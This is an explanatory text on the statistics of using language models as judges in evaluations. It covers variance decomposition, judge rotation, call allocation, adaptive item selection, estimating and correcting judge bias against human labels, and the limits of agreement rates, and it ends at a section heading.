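A D-study is fairly robust to violations of its model's assumptions. In Messing's simulations, five kinds of violation changed the projected figures by at most 9%. When the assumptions held, the D-study identified the most useful single change to the design 98% of the time.

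### Messing's total evaluation error

Messing applies this method to language models in a framework he calls total evaluation error. His model adds effects for prompt wording, temperature (the setting that controls how random a language model's output is), and interactions between pairs of factors. For example, he includes a prompt×judge component because some prompts may suit some judges better than others.

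**Safety judgments.** Messing's first study uses AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, which funded his work. He collected responses from four systems to 36 of the benchmark's prompts, covering 12 kinds of hazard, and dropped three refusals, leaving 141 responses. Three judges scored each response eight times under every combination of five prompt wordings and three temperatures, for a total of 50,760 calls.

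The choice of judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall safety rate, even after averaging over the panel of three. Differences between responses within a hazard category contributed 20.8%, item×judge disagreement 16.7% and prompt×judge interactions 12.4%. Prompt wording on its own and random variation between repeated calls each contributed less than 0.5%. About 94% of the responses were clearly safe, and most of the disagreement concerned the remaining borderline cases.

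Polishing the prompt or repeating the calls would therefore have gained an evaluator very little. Using three judges and three prompts with no repeats cost nine times as much as using one of each, and reduced the standard error by 49%. The full set of five prompts, three judges and eight repeats cost 120 times as much as one judge and one prompt, and reduced the standard error by only a further 5%. For evaluators who can't afford more calls, using fewer items and more judges lowered the standard error by 9% at the same cost.

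**A fixed budget on MMLU.** MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions with an answer key, so Messing could test the method on it without a judge. He compared three ways of spending the same number of calls on a pool of 200 questions. The first asked each question three times with the same prompt. The second asked each question once, which covered more questions, but it stopped improving when the pool ran out. The third, the D-study design, also covered as many questions as possible first, then used the remaining calls on other prompt wordings. With a large budget, its error against the answer key was about half that of the first design.

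The variance components depend heavily on what goes into the pilot. In this study, Messing left out a fifth prompt that didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, because many of its responses were cut off before they reached an answer. If he had scored those responses as wrong, prompt-related effects would have made up 70% of the variance. An evaluator who included a broken prompt like this in the pilot would conclude that they should average over many wordings, when it would be better to drop the broken prompt.

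The pilot can be small. Messing reports that a small sample led to the same broad advice as a full run several times larger.

**Agreement with human votes.** Chatbot Arena includes human votes, so Messing could check the judges against them. Three judges scored 4,676 matches under five prompts. When judges rated each response from 1 to 5, averaging over all fifteen judge-prompt combinations raised agreement with the human vote from 67.0% to 72.5%. When judges picked the better response directly, averaging raised agreement only from 68.3% to 69.6%.

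Averaging therefore removed errors that mattered to voters, as it should when judges make different mistakes. Averaging would not remove a preference that all three judges share, such as one for longer answers. The agreement rate doesn't show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from such preferences and how much from voters who disagree with each other.

Messing also tested whether the D-study predicts where averaging helps most. Across four question categories, the projected reductions in standard error and the observed gains in agreement had a rank correlation of 0.80. This is weak evidence, because with only four categories a random ordering would give a correlation at least that high one time in six.

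Developers can also use noise to inflate their scores by submitting K equally good variants of a model and publishing only the best result. The expected inflation is the standard deviation of the noise multiplied by the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, which is about 2.0 for K = 27. Messing chose 27 because Singh and colleagues had documented 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before its launch.

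He estimated the inflation in Elo points, the rating scale that Chatbot Arena uses, for different ways of deciding the matches:

| How the leaderboard decides matches | Inflation with a median of 163 matches per model | Projected inflation with 3,464 |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 45 | 10 |
| One judge, one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Three judges, five prompts | 32 | 7 |

A lead of 41 points corresponds to winning about 56% of matches. Running more matches with a single judge and prompt helps little, because it doesn't reduce the noise from the choice of judge and prompt. Likewise, if an evaluator tries several configurations on one system and reports the most favourable score, that score will be too high on average, even if each configuration is unbiased.

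Many published intervals are narrower still, because they count only the variation between reruns of the same tasks. Messing reanalyzed 22,198 trials from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of how well models use the command line, covering 17 models and six scaffolds. The leaderboard's own intervals separate four of the 16 pairs of models with adjacent ranks. When Messing included the variation between tasks and scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

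Despite its name, Messing's total evaluation error measures reliability, meaning how far a result would change if the evaluator repeated the procedure with other items, prompts or judges. It has no term for b, so if every judge scored every response 0.08 higher, its components would stay the same. Messing leaves the question of whether the judges are correct to outside labels, which he used in the MMLU and Chatbot Arena studies. He also points out that the model omits interactions between the judge and the system under test, so a judge's favouritism toward one developer's systems would not appear as a separate component.

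### Rotating the judges

Calling four judges on every item takes four times as many calls as using one, which is why the four-judge design in the table above covers only 100 items. With the same number of calls, an evaluator can have each judge score a different quarter of 400 items. The judge component still shrinks to 0.001, and the item component falls from 0.0004 to 0.0001, which lowers V from 0.0015 to 0.0012.

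Zhu and colleagues' CyclicJudge shuffles the questions and then assigns the judges in a fixed rotation, so that each judge scores an equal share. Many benchmarks group their questions by topic, so without shuffling, the rotation could keep giving the same judge the same kind of question.

Their variance formula covers a test with n questions, g answers to each question, and k judges drawn from a panel of P:

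V = s²(question)/n + s²(answer)/(ng) + s²(residual)/(ngk) + [s²(judge)/k] × (P − k)/(P − 1).

The last fraction is 1 when the evaluator uses one judge and 0 when they use the whole panel. In Messing's formula, by contrast, the judge term shrinks in proportion to 1/k but never reaches zero. The formulas differ because Zhu and colleagues want the average score of one particular panel, so using the whole panel leaves no judges unsampled. Messing's interval also allows for judges outside the panel, so in his Chatbot Arena simulation it was wider than necessary for the average of the fifteen combinations he had. His estimate of the judge component may still be too small to account for those outside judges. He divides the sum of the squared offsets by the number of judges, whereas the usual estimate for a larger population divides by one less. With three judges, the usual estimate would make the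 component 50% larger.

The choice of judge contributes most of the variance in Zhu and colleagues' results. For Qwen 2.5 7B on the 80 questions of MT-Bench, with one answer per question and one judge, V is about 0.988, and the choice of judge accounts for 0.947 of that. Doubling the number of questions would reduce V by only 2%. Rotating the five judges across the same 80 answers takes no more judgments than using one judge, and reduces V to about 0.041.

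With five calls per question, an evaluator has more options. The variances below come from Zhu and colleagues' components for Qwen and omit the question term, which is the same for every option. Zhu and colleagues also drew repeated subsamples of the scores for all five models, and the last column shows how often each option's top model differed from the full panel's.

| Five judge calls per question | Variance for Qwen | Different top model |
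|---|---|---|
| Five answers, same judge throughout | 0.951 | 51.3% |
| Five answers, a random judge for each | 0.0067 | 32.8% |
| One answer, all five judges | 0.0070 | 27.2% |
| Five answers, judges in rotation | 0.0044 | 20.0% |

Rotation does better than having all five judges score one answer because it also averages over five answers. It does better than random assignment because each judge scores the same number of answers, so the judges' offsets cancel exactly. The advantage over random assignment is proportionally smaller if the evaluator wants to generalize to new questions, because the question term then adds 0.019 to every row. Rotation then reduces Qwen's variance by about 9% instead of 35%.

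Even with 50 calls per question, the single judge picked a different top model from the panel's about half the time, whereas rotation did so 0.2% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues' other benchmark was MindEval, in which a model holds ten-turn mental health support sessions with simulated patients. Its 50 scenarios use the same rubrics and vary little in difficulty, so the judge component is again the largest by far. But the models' scores are further apart, and four of the five judges ranked the models in the same order. A single judge picked a different top model 20% of the time, while the three options that use several judges never did. On this benchmark an evaluator needs several judges, but how it divides the work among them makes no difference to the ranking.

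The two benchmarks also show that an evaluator can't estimate a judge's leniency once and reuse it. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval. Rotation also isn't always the cheapest design, because the proof that it is optimal assumes that all judges cost the same per call.

The "judge bias" that rotation removes is a judge's deviation from the panel's average. Rotation doesn't remove the error in that average itself. Even the panel's ranking of models depends on which judges it includes. On MT-Bench, the full panel gives Gemini 3 Flash an average of 8.75 and GPT-5.2 8.72. Without Gemini as a judge, the two would tie at 8.47. The variance formula doesn't show which panel is closer to the truth, and Zhu and colleagues recommend checking the panel against human or expert ratings.

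### Dividing calls between items

So far, every item has received the same number of calls. But a judge may give one reply the same score every time and another a different score each time, which suggests moving calls from the first to the second. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) presents two algorithms for this, designed to minimize the largest error in any item's average score.

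The simpler one, ROBIN, assumes the evaluator knows the variance of the judge's scores on each item. It makes each new call on the item whose variance divided by its number of calls so far is largest, so the number of calls on each item ends up proportional to its variance. With 100 calls for two replies whose scores have variances of 0.09 and 0.01, ROBIN makes 90 calls on the first and 10 on the second, and both averages then have a variance of 0.001. With 50 calls each, the variances would be 0.0018 and 0.0002.

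In practice the evaluator doesn't know the variances, so the second algorithm, ROBIN-HOOD, first makes the same number of calls on each item to estimate them. It then follows the same rule, but uses a cautious upper estimate of each variance so that it doesn't make too few calls on an item whose first few scores happened to agree.

Saha and colleagues compared ROBIN-HOOD with equal allocation on 1,000 responses from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings. They collected 30 ratings of each response from each of two small judges and simulated further calls by drawing from these. When GPT-4.1 nano rated helpfulness, equal allocation had a largest error of 0.291 points after 100,000 calls, while ROBIN-HOOD reached 0.265 after 50,000. The reduction in calls depends on a setting for the length of ROBIN-HOOD's equal-allocation phase, which they tuned on these experiments. With a poor setting,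 the error stopped falling and the advantage had almost disappeared by 50,000 calls.

This method is useful if the evaluator needs an accurate score for each item, such as when filtering training data. It doesn't help if they only want the average over all the items. In the example with two replies, the average of the two scores has a variance of 0.0005 under both ROBIN and equal allocation. The two allocations always give the same variance for the average, because the gain on noisy items exactly offsets the loss on steady ones. The variance of the average is lowest when the number of calls is proportional to each item's standard deviation. In the example, that means 75 and 25 calls, and a variance of 0.0004. If more items are available, scoring new ones usually reduces the variance more than any number of extra calls on old ones.

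Saha and colleagues also assume that the judge's errors average to zero on every item. If a judge gives a bad reply full marks on every call, its scores for that reply have no variance, so the algorithm makes as few calls on it as possible. This is sensible, since more calls wouldn't reveal the mistake. But an evaluator should not use the same rule to decide which replies to send to human raters, because it would miss the judge's most consistent errors.

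The tested system may also vary between attempts, and how much it varies helps determine whether to add more questions or more attempts per question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the institute's statistical guide, gives an example from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent between attempts, but their success varied more between questions.

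A pass/fail score with a mean of 0.83 has a total variance of about 0.14 for a single attempt. Suppose that 0.12 of this lies between questions on the first task but only 0.06 on the second. With 100 questions, going from one attempt per question to ten reduces V from 0.0014 to about 0.0012 on the first task and to about 0.0007 on the second. This illustrative example shows why two tasks with the same average score can call for different designs.

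NIST estimates these components with a generalized linear mixed model, which adapts the mixed model to pass/fail scores by estimating each system's underlying capability and each question's difficulty. In an evaluation of 22 models on three benchmarks, it gave narrower confidence intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging. It gains this precision by making more assumptions, which the evaluator can partly check against the data. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would suit judge scores better than their own, which ignores the scale's upper and lower limits, but they kept the simpler model because it gives an explicit variance formula.

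The estimated difficulties can also reveal problems with a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, NIST found only a weak relationship between the difficulty the question writers assigned and the difficulty for models. Models may find different questions hard than people do, or the writers' labels may be wrong.

### Choosing informative items

If the evaluator already knows how difficult each item is, they can choose the items that reveal most about a particular system. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, adapt a method from adaptive school tests, which give each pupil harder or easier questions depending on their answers so far. In the standard model for right-or-wrong answers, the probability of success is

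p = 1/(1 + e^(−a(t − d))),

where t is the system's ability, d is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply success depends on the gap between them. The Fisher information from one answer is a²p(1 − p). An item that the system has a 50% chance of getting right therefore provides about 2.8 times as much information as one that it has a 90% chance of getting right.

Judges often give grades instead of passes and failures. Balkır and colleagues rescale these grades to run from 0 to 1 and assume that their variance is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is now the expected grade. The most informative items are again those with an expected grade near one half.

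To rank several models, the procedure first gives each one at least ten items. It then selects neighbouring models whose order is still uncertain and gives one of them another item, favouring models with uncertain scores and low running costs. It stops when every neighbouring pair is ordered with 95% confidence or the budget runs out, and reports any unresolved pairs as ties.

They tested the procedure on nine combinations of dataset and scoring method, estimating item difficulties from 17 models and ranking four others. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With 2% of the items, the procedure's average τ with the ranking from the whole benchmark was 0.75, compared with 0.62 for the same number of random items. When it ranked one model above another with confidence, the order was right 99% of the time.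 But it labeled 51% of pairs as ties, about twice the share that were tied on the full data.

These savings don't account for estimating the difficulties, which requires running many models on the whole benchmark. Balkır and colleagues calculate that the method breaks even after about 70 further models, so it suits a benchmark regularly used to test new models better than a one-off evaluation like that of the complaints assistant.

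A cheaper alternative is to choose a fixed set of informative items and give it to every model. This did nearly as well on average, with a τ of 0.71, but it was much less reliable when the new models came from different developers than the models used to choose the items. Only one of the nine combinations used a language model as the judge, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. In that combination, when the new models came from different developers, the fixed set had a τ of −0.27, so its ranking was closer to the reverse of the correct one. The adaptive procedure had a τ of 0.57 and random items had a τ of −0.07.

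In all these tests, the right ranking is the one the same scoring method gives on the whole benchmark. Balkır and colleagues explicitly leave aside whether that ranking reflects the models' capabilities, so a biased judge could score perfectly on their measure. They also mention that the TruthfulQA judge belongs to the same family as some of the models it scored, and advise evaluators to avoid this.

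Selecting items by information could hide a judge's bias. Before choosing items, the procedure removes any on which models with low overall scores tend to do better than models with high ones. If the judge is sound, such items are probably flawed. But if the judge generally overrates wordy answers, wordy models will have high overall scores, and an item on which the judge correctly marks them down will look flawed. The procedure would then discard some of the best evidence of the judge's bias.

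## Estimating bias from human labels and adding it to variance

An evaluator needs the human labels in a calibration set to detect a bias that all the judges share. Calculating the bias from these labels is simple, but a hundred of them often leave the estimate very uncertain.

### The mean difference between judge and human

For each item in the calibration set, the evaluator subtracts the human label from the judge's score. The mean of these differences, written b̂, is an estimate of the bias b. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √m.

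Suppose support managers label 100 of the assistant's replies as acceptable (1) or not (0). Configuration A's scores are 0.08 higher than the labels on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.45. The standard error is 0.45/√100 = 0.045, so the 95% interval for A's bias runs from −0.008 to 0.168, which includes zero. Configuration B's mean difference is 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives a standard error of 0.05 and an interval from −0.078 to 0.118.

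The differences vary this much because each reply has a single label, which is either 0 or 1. If judge A gives a reply 0.6, the difference is either 0.6 or −0.4, even if 0.6 is a sensible grade. Judge B's differences can only be −1, 0 or 1, and a standard deviation of 0.5 means it disagrees with the managers on about a quarter of the replies.

To get the standard error down to 0.02, the evaluator would need about 500 labels for A and 625 for B. If A's mean difference stayed at 0.08, its interval would exclude zero with about 122 labels or more. Excluding zero for a difference as small as B's would take about 2,400 labels.

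### Why the squared estimate is too large

Total error contains b², so the obvious next step is to square b̂. But the square is too large on average, because

E[b̂²] = b² + Var(b̂).

This is the decomposition of mean squared error again, applied to the estimate of the bias. Sampling error pushes b̂ up as often as down, but squaring makes both positive. With 100 labels and differences that have a standard deviation of 0.5, an unbiased judge would have an average b̂² of 0.0025, the same as a judge with a bias of 0.05 and unlimited labels.

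The repair is to subtract the estimated variance of b̂, and to replace the result with zero if it is negative:

score = max(b̂² − s²/m, 0) + V,

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. This formula comes from the focused information criterion, which Gerda Claeskens and Nils Lid Hjort introduced in 2003 and which Claeskens and Hjort (2026), in *Focused Information Criteria*, review. They built it to choose among statistical models when a researcher wants to estimate one particular quantity, which they call the focus. Older criteria such as Akaike's score a model's overall fit and complexity without regard to what the researcher will use it for. The focused criterion instead estimates the mean squared error that each model would give for the focus, and picks the model with the smallest.

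*Model Selection via Focused Information Criteria for Complex Data in Ecology and Evolution* (Claeskens, Cunen and Hjort, 2026) applies this method to counts of bird species in 14 areas of vegetation in the Andes. It compares 113 models for estimating the expected number of species in one of those areas, Chiles. The largest model used 11 parameters and estimated 38.3 species, with a standard error of 6.1. The smallest ignored every feature of the area and estimated 20.7, with a standard error of 2.2. Choosing by variance alone would favour the smallest model over the largest, even though its estimated bias of −19 made it far worse. The criterion chose a model that used only the distance from Ecuador. That model estimated 38.9 species with a standard error of 4.4, and its estimated bias was zero after truncation.

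The best judge depends on the estimand, just as the best statistical model does. Cunen and Hjort (2019), in *Confidence Distributions for FIC scores*, estimated the chance that a particular pregnant smoker would have a baby of low birth weight. The simplest of their eight models had the best score. When they estimated the same chance for an otherwise identical non-smoker, that model was one of the two worst.

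### Scoring A, B and the human labels

Claeskens and colleagues estimate each candidate's bias by subtracting the estimate of a large "wide" model, which they assume is correct, from the candidate's estimate. In an evaluation, human labels can serve as the wide model because they are assumed to be unbiased, though they are noisier than the judge, which may be biased.

This analogy brings several assumptions with it. The labels must be right on average, as the wide model must be. The 100 labelled replies must be a random sample of the replies the evaluator wants to know about. They must also be independent, or s²/m will be the wrong variance to subtract. The focus must be the same quantity for every candidate, so the evaluator can't compare a judge that grades politeness with one that grades acceptability without treating both judges' results as estimates of the same pass rate.

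The 2003 version, like Wiens's design theory, assumes that the gap between the model and the truth shrinks as data accumulate. A judge's bias doesn't shrink with more data, so the version that Claeskens and colleagues use for a fixed wide model, which drops this assumption, is the closer match.

With 400 judged replies and 100 labels, the scores are:

| | A | B | Human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
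| Squared mean difference | 0.0064 | 0.0004 | – |
| Sampling variance to subtract | 0.0020 | 0.0025 | – |
| Corrected squared bias | 0.0044 | 0 | 0 (assumed) |
| Variance | 0.0002 | 0.0006 | 0.0025 |
| Score | 0.0046 | 0.0006 | 0.0025 |

The rule selects B. It also ranks the 100 labels alone above the 400 scores from judge A, even though A has by far the smallest variance of the three.

A's score of 0.0046 is lower than its actual total error of 0.0066 because the mean difference in this sample happens to equal the true bias, so subtracting the sampling variance removes too much. Over many calibration sets, the squared difference would average 0.0084, and subtracting the sampling variance would give the correct 0.0064.

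Claeskens and colleagues also derive how much bias a candidate can have and still beat the wide model. For the complaints assistant, a judge beats the labels alone if b² is less than 0.0025 minus the judge's variance. Judge A's bias can therefore be up to 0.048 in either direction, and judge B's up to 0.043. Both limits are about one standard error of b̂, so 100 labels aren't enough to tell reliably whether a judge's bias is within its limit.

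More labels would settle the question, but they also make the judge less useful. With 500 labels, the human average has a variance of 0.0005, which is lower than B's total error of 0.0010. An evaluator with enough labels to measure the bias well could report the human average alone, or combine the labels with the judge's scores in a corrected estimate.

### What truncation hides

B's corrected squared bias is zero because its observed difference of 0.02 is smaller than its standard error, but B may still be biased. The square root of its score is 0.025, which looks like a precise measurement, but the interval for its bias extends to 0.118. A judge with the same standard error would get a corrected squared bias of zero nearly half the time if its true bias were 0.05, and about 16% of the time if it were 0.10.

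Cunen and Hjort calculate that when the true bias is zero, the corrected squared bias is negative, and so truncated to zero, 68% of the time. Truncation also raises the average estimate, so about half of the original overshoot returns for an unbiased judge. Claeskens and colleagues accept estimates with or without truncation, provided that the analyst uses the same version for every candidate.

Truncation also creates ties, which is a more serious problem for choosing judges. Any judge whose mean difference is within one standard error of zero gets an estimated squared bias of zero, so the evaluator ranks these judges by variance alone. With 100 labels, a difference as large as 0.05 can be treated as zero. A difference of that size adds 0.0025 to total error, several times the variances of 0.0002 and 0.0006 that decide the ranking.

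If A's observed difference is below about 0.049, A's score will be lower than B's regardless of B's labels. With a true bias of 0.08 and a standard error of 0.045, this happens about a quarter of the time. So total-error selection with 100 labels picks the wrong judge at least that often, even though A has four times B's bias in this example. With 500 labels, it picks the wrong judge less than 1% of the time.

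Cunen and Hjort propose reporting the uncertainty of each score as a confidence distribution, which attaches a level of confidence to every possible value of the total error. An analyst can then rank candidates by the median of this distribution or by a higher quantile. In the complaints example, the median for B still has zero bias. But at the 90% quantile, B's total error is 0.0066 and A's is 0.019, both above the 0.0025 of the human labels alone. A cautious evaluator would therefore report the labels, whereas the truncated score favours B by a factor of four. The evaluator should choose the quantile before seeing the results, because it reflects how much risk they are willing to accept.

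### Comparing judges on the same items

Every candidate should score the same labelled items. If A and B each had their own 100 labelled replies, the estimated gap between their biases would have a standard error of about 0.067, larger than the gap of 0.06. On shared replies, the human label appears in both differences and cancels when the evaluator subtracts one from the other, leaving A's score minus B's score. If this has a standard deviation of 0.4 across replies, the standard error of the gap is 0.04 with 100 replies.

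Because the labels cancel, the evaluator doesn't need them for this step and can use all 400 judged replies. This reduces the standard error to 0.02 and gives an interval for the gap from about 0.02 to 0.10, so judge scores alone are enough to establish that A is more lenient than B.

The labels can't establish which judge is closer to the truth. A has the larger bias if the true pass rate is below the midpoint of the two judges' means, (0.56 + 0.50)/2 = 0.53, and B does if it is above. The pass rate estimated from the labels is 0.05 below the midpoint, with a standard error of about 0.043. This is modest evidence that B is less biased, and reaching the usual standard of statistical significance would take about 290 labels.

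Trying many judges is risky for the same reason. The judge with the smallest observed bias is the one whose average is closest to the average of the labels. With enough candidates, some judge will land close to the average of the 100 labels, even if that average is off by chance. The evaluator would then be reporting roughly the human average, which has a standard error of 0.05, while the judge's score appears to have a standard error of only 0.025. A fresh set of labels would give an estimate of the winning judge's bias that is unaffected by the selection.

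### Agreement rates and bias

Instead of estimating bias, many evaluators report how often a judge agrees with people, and take a high rate as evidence that its scores are accurate. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, show why this doesn't follow. In the notation used here, a pass/fail judge has a bias of

b = (1 − θ)(1 − q0) − θ(1 − q1),

which is the share of answers it wrongly passes minus the share it wrongly fails. Disagreement is the sum of the same two shares. So the agreement rate depends on how many errors the judge makes, and the bias depends on how evenly they fall in the two directions.

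Suppose 480 of 1,000 replies are acceptable, and a judge agrees with the managers on 90% of the 1,000. The judge reports a pass rate of 58% if its 100 errors are all wrong passes, 38% if they are all wrong failures, and 48% if they are evenly split. Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that, apart from some extreme cases, an agreement rate of r is compatible with a bias of 1 − r in either direction. This limit on the bias is too loose to be useful. Two systems could have errors in opposite directions, so a judge with 90% agreement on both is only certain to rank them correctly if their true scores differ by more than 20 points. The best models often differ by a few points at most, so ranking them with certainty would require agreement above 99% on every one.

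Choosing the judge with the highest agreement can therefore increase total error. Judge B agrees with the managers on about 75% of replies. Suppose a third judge, C, agrees on 92%, but all of its errors are wrong passes. C's bias is 0.08, and with 400 replies its total error is 0.0070, seven times B's 0.0010. B is therefore better for estimating the pass rate, but C would be the right choice for filtering out bad replies because it is more likely to be correct on any individual reply.

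Even a judge that ignores the replies can have high agreement. If 90% of replies are acceptable, a judge that passes 90% of them at random agrees with the managers 82% of the time and has no bias. It would still pass 90% of replies from a system whose true pass rate is 50%.

Accurate judges can also rank systems in exactly the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of true-or-false questions correctly, and marks other models' answers as correct when they match its own. Two stronger models get 85% and 95% right, and all their mistakes are on questions that the judge also gets wrong. The 85% model matches the judge on the 80% of questions that both get right and the 15% that both get wrong, so it scores 95%. The 95% model makes the same mistake as the judge on only 5% of the questions, so it scores 85%, losing a mark for each question that it gets right and the judge gets wrong.

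Dorner and colleagues reproduced this reversal on MMLU with GPT-4 as the judge, which had an accuracy of 84%. They compared Claude Sonnet with artificial versions of it in which they had corrected some wrong answers. They built these versions to fit the theory, but the order was also badly scrambled in a more realistic test, where Llama 3 70B, with an accuracy of 79%, judged the ten models that led the benchmark in July 2024. Their paper is mainly about how many labels a judge can save, which is at most half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it marks.

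### Choosing which items to label

With a fixed number of labels, an evaluator can sometimes learn more by choosing the items carefully. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, developed a method for estimating how well a judge's scores correlate with human ratings. It uses other language models as stand-ins for people:

1. The judge and several other models score every item.
2. The evaluator calculates how strongly the judge's scores correlate with those of the other models over the whole set.
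3. The evaluator draws 20 random subsets of the size they can afford to label, and calculates the same correlation within each.
4. People label the subset whose correlation is closest to the one for the whole set.
5. The evaluator reports the correlation between the judge and the human labels on that subset.

The method works if a subset that is typical of how models agree with one another is also typical of how the judge agrees with people.

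Unell and colleagues tested Metric Match on 15 sets of human ratings, covering stories, news summaries and medical texts. Each of five models served in turn as the judge, with the other four as stand-ins, and the number of labels ranged from 5 to 50. On average, the error was 18.7% lower than with random subsets, and Metric Match needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. In a medical example, it needed 25 expert labels instead of 50, which saves about $1,042 at five minutes per label and $500 an hour.

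The benefit in any single use is much less certain. Metric Match had the lower average error in 83.8% of comparisons, but it beat a random subset in only 53.8% of individual trials. Unell and colleagues derive a formula linking this win rate to the quality of the chosen subset. By this formula, Metric Match picks on average about the 9.7th best of the 20 candidates, while a random pick would average 10.5th. The average error falls by much more than this small improvement in rank would suggest, so the method may work mainly by avoiding the occasional very unrepresentative subset.

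Metric Match was designed for a target other than b. Three of its four measures don't change if the judge adds a constant to every score: Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations, and the version of the intraclass correlation that Unell and colleagues chose. The fourth, Krippendorff's α, falls when the judge is systematically lenient, and it showed the smallest improvement, at 9.1%. The method also doesn't sample at random, so an evaluator who used its subset to estimate b couldn't rely on s/√m as the standard error.

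A simple alternative is to estimate b from random samples taken within groups defined by the judge's verdict. Suppose the managers reject 27% of the replies that judge B passes and accept 23% of those it fails. If B passes half of the 400 replies, the evaluator can label 50 passes and 50 failures. The estimated bias is still 0.5 × 0.27 − 0.5 × 0.23 = 0.02, but its standard error falls from 0.050 to 0.045, which simple random sampling would need 123 labels to match. If the evaluator takes equal numbers from groups of unequal size, they have to weight each group by its share of all replies, or the sampling plan will bias the estimate.

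### When the human labels are wrong

The mean difference between the judge's scores and the human labels is the judge's bias minus the raters' bias. If the raters are wrong on average, an evaluator who treats their labels as the truth will attribute the raters' errors to the judge, or miss errors that the judge and raters share.

Careless mistakes are the simplest case. Suppose each manager mislabels one reply in ten at random. With a true pass rate of 0.48, the mistakes nearly cancel and the labels average 0.484, so they mainly add noise. Judge B mislabelled 18.8% of answers in the earlier example, and careless managers would raise its apparent error rate to 25%, the rate in this example. But at a true pass rate of 0.90, managers have many more acceptable replies to mislabel than unacceptable ones, so the labels average only 0.82 and a perfect judge would appear to have a bias of +0.08.

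Labelling more items doesn't remove this error. Asking three managers about each reply and taking the majority answer would reduce the error rate to 2.8% if their mistakes were independent, and the labels would then average about 0.88. Dorner and colleagues note that their results apply to any biased evaluator, including poorly instructed crowdworkers. Crowdworkers' labels need correcting too if even their majority vote often differs from what experts would say.

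A majority vote can't resolve legitimate disagreement. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates three reasons why human ratings of one item differ. Raters may interpret the task differently, they may make mistakes, or they may find more than one answer reasonable but have to choose one.

This last effect can change the majority label without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 45% of managers consider a reply acceptable, 25% consider it unacceptable, and 30% think either verdict is defensible. If the last group gives the reply the benefit of the doubt, 75% of managers will mark it acceptable, but otherwise only 45% will. A judge that treats borderline replies differently from these managers will seem biased, although it may understand the replies equally well.

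Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters for choosing a judge by having five commercial models rate the toxicity of comments from the public Civil Comments dataset. The judge selected by a common validation method performed 34% worse than the one they selected after accounting for ambiguity. The test covered only one dataset and one property, and their model assumes that all raters make mistakes at the same rate and resolve ambiguous cases in the same way. But the remedy is easy to try. Raters can select every answer they consider reasonable, or use a "maybe" option that the instructions reserve for cases where both answers are reasonable.

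Even if we knew what every rater thinks, we would still have to decide how to turn their opinions into θ. Guerdan and colleagues count an item as positive if the share of raters who would label it positive reaches a cutoff, and they describe the cutoff as a policy decision. Suppose all managers accept 30% of the replies, two-fifths of managers accept another 40%, and none accept the rest. The average manager accepts 46% of replies, but only 30% of replies have majority support. This 16-point gap is twice judge A's bias, and collecting more labels cannot settle which figure to report.

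Labels can also be accurate but come from the wrong population. A judge's bias depends on the system being judged, so, as Dorner and colleagues point out, an evaluator has to estimate it separately for each system. Suppose the only labels available are for an earlier assistant with a true pass rate of 0.65. If judge A still gives acceptable replies 0.75 on average and unacceptable ones 0.385, its mean score on that assistant is 0.622, a bias of −0.028. Judge B, with the same sensitivity and specificity as before, has a bias of −0.044. With enough labels from the earlier assistant, the evaluator would conclude that A is the less biased judge, even though A's bias on the current assistant is four times as large as B's.

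The same can happen when the labelled replies come from the current assistant but aren't typical of its work. Replies that customers complained about are often the easiest to get labels for, because someone has already reviewed them, but they are also likely to be worse than average. If only 20% of them were acceptable, A's bias on them would be +0.26, compared with +0.125 for B. The evaluator would choose the right judge, but would reject both judges if the alternative were human labels alone.

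## Correcting judge bias and the variance this adds

An evaluator can use human labels to remove a judge's bias from the score, instead of searching for a judge with a small bias. This adds variance because the correction is estimated from a limited number of labels. If the judge is weak, the added variance can be so large that the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge and average the human labels.

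### The Rogan-Gladen correction

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The same method works for a pass/fail judge. It starts from the formula for the judge's expected pass rate, which simplifies to

p = θ·J + (1 − q0).

Solving for θ and substituting the observed pass rate, p̂, gives

θ̂ = (p̂ + q0 − 1)/J.

Subtracting 1 − q0 removes the pass rate the judge would give even if every answer were unacceptable. Dividing by J then undoes the judge's shrinkage.

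Suppose a judge with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.8 passes 600 of 1,000 replies. J is 0.7, so the corrected estimate is (0.60 + 0.80 − 1)/0.7 = 0.571. Dividing by J also multiplies the variance from sampling error in p̂ by 1/J², which is about 2 here and would be about 11 if J were 0.3.

These factors assume that the evaluator knows q1 and q0 exactly. In practice they estimate q1 from the m1 acceptable replies in the calibration set and q0 from the m0 unacceptable ones. For large samples, the variance is then approximately

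V = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1] / J².

With 200 randomly chosen labels, about 114 would be for acceptable replies and 86 for unacceptable ones. The 1,000 judged replies contribute 0.0005 to the variance, the uncertainty about q0 contributes 0.0007, and the uncertainty about q1 contributes 0.0005, which gives a standard error of 0.041. But the plain average of the 200 human labels has a standard error of 0.035, so the evaluator would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge scores.

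### Intervals and the allocation of labels

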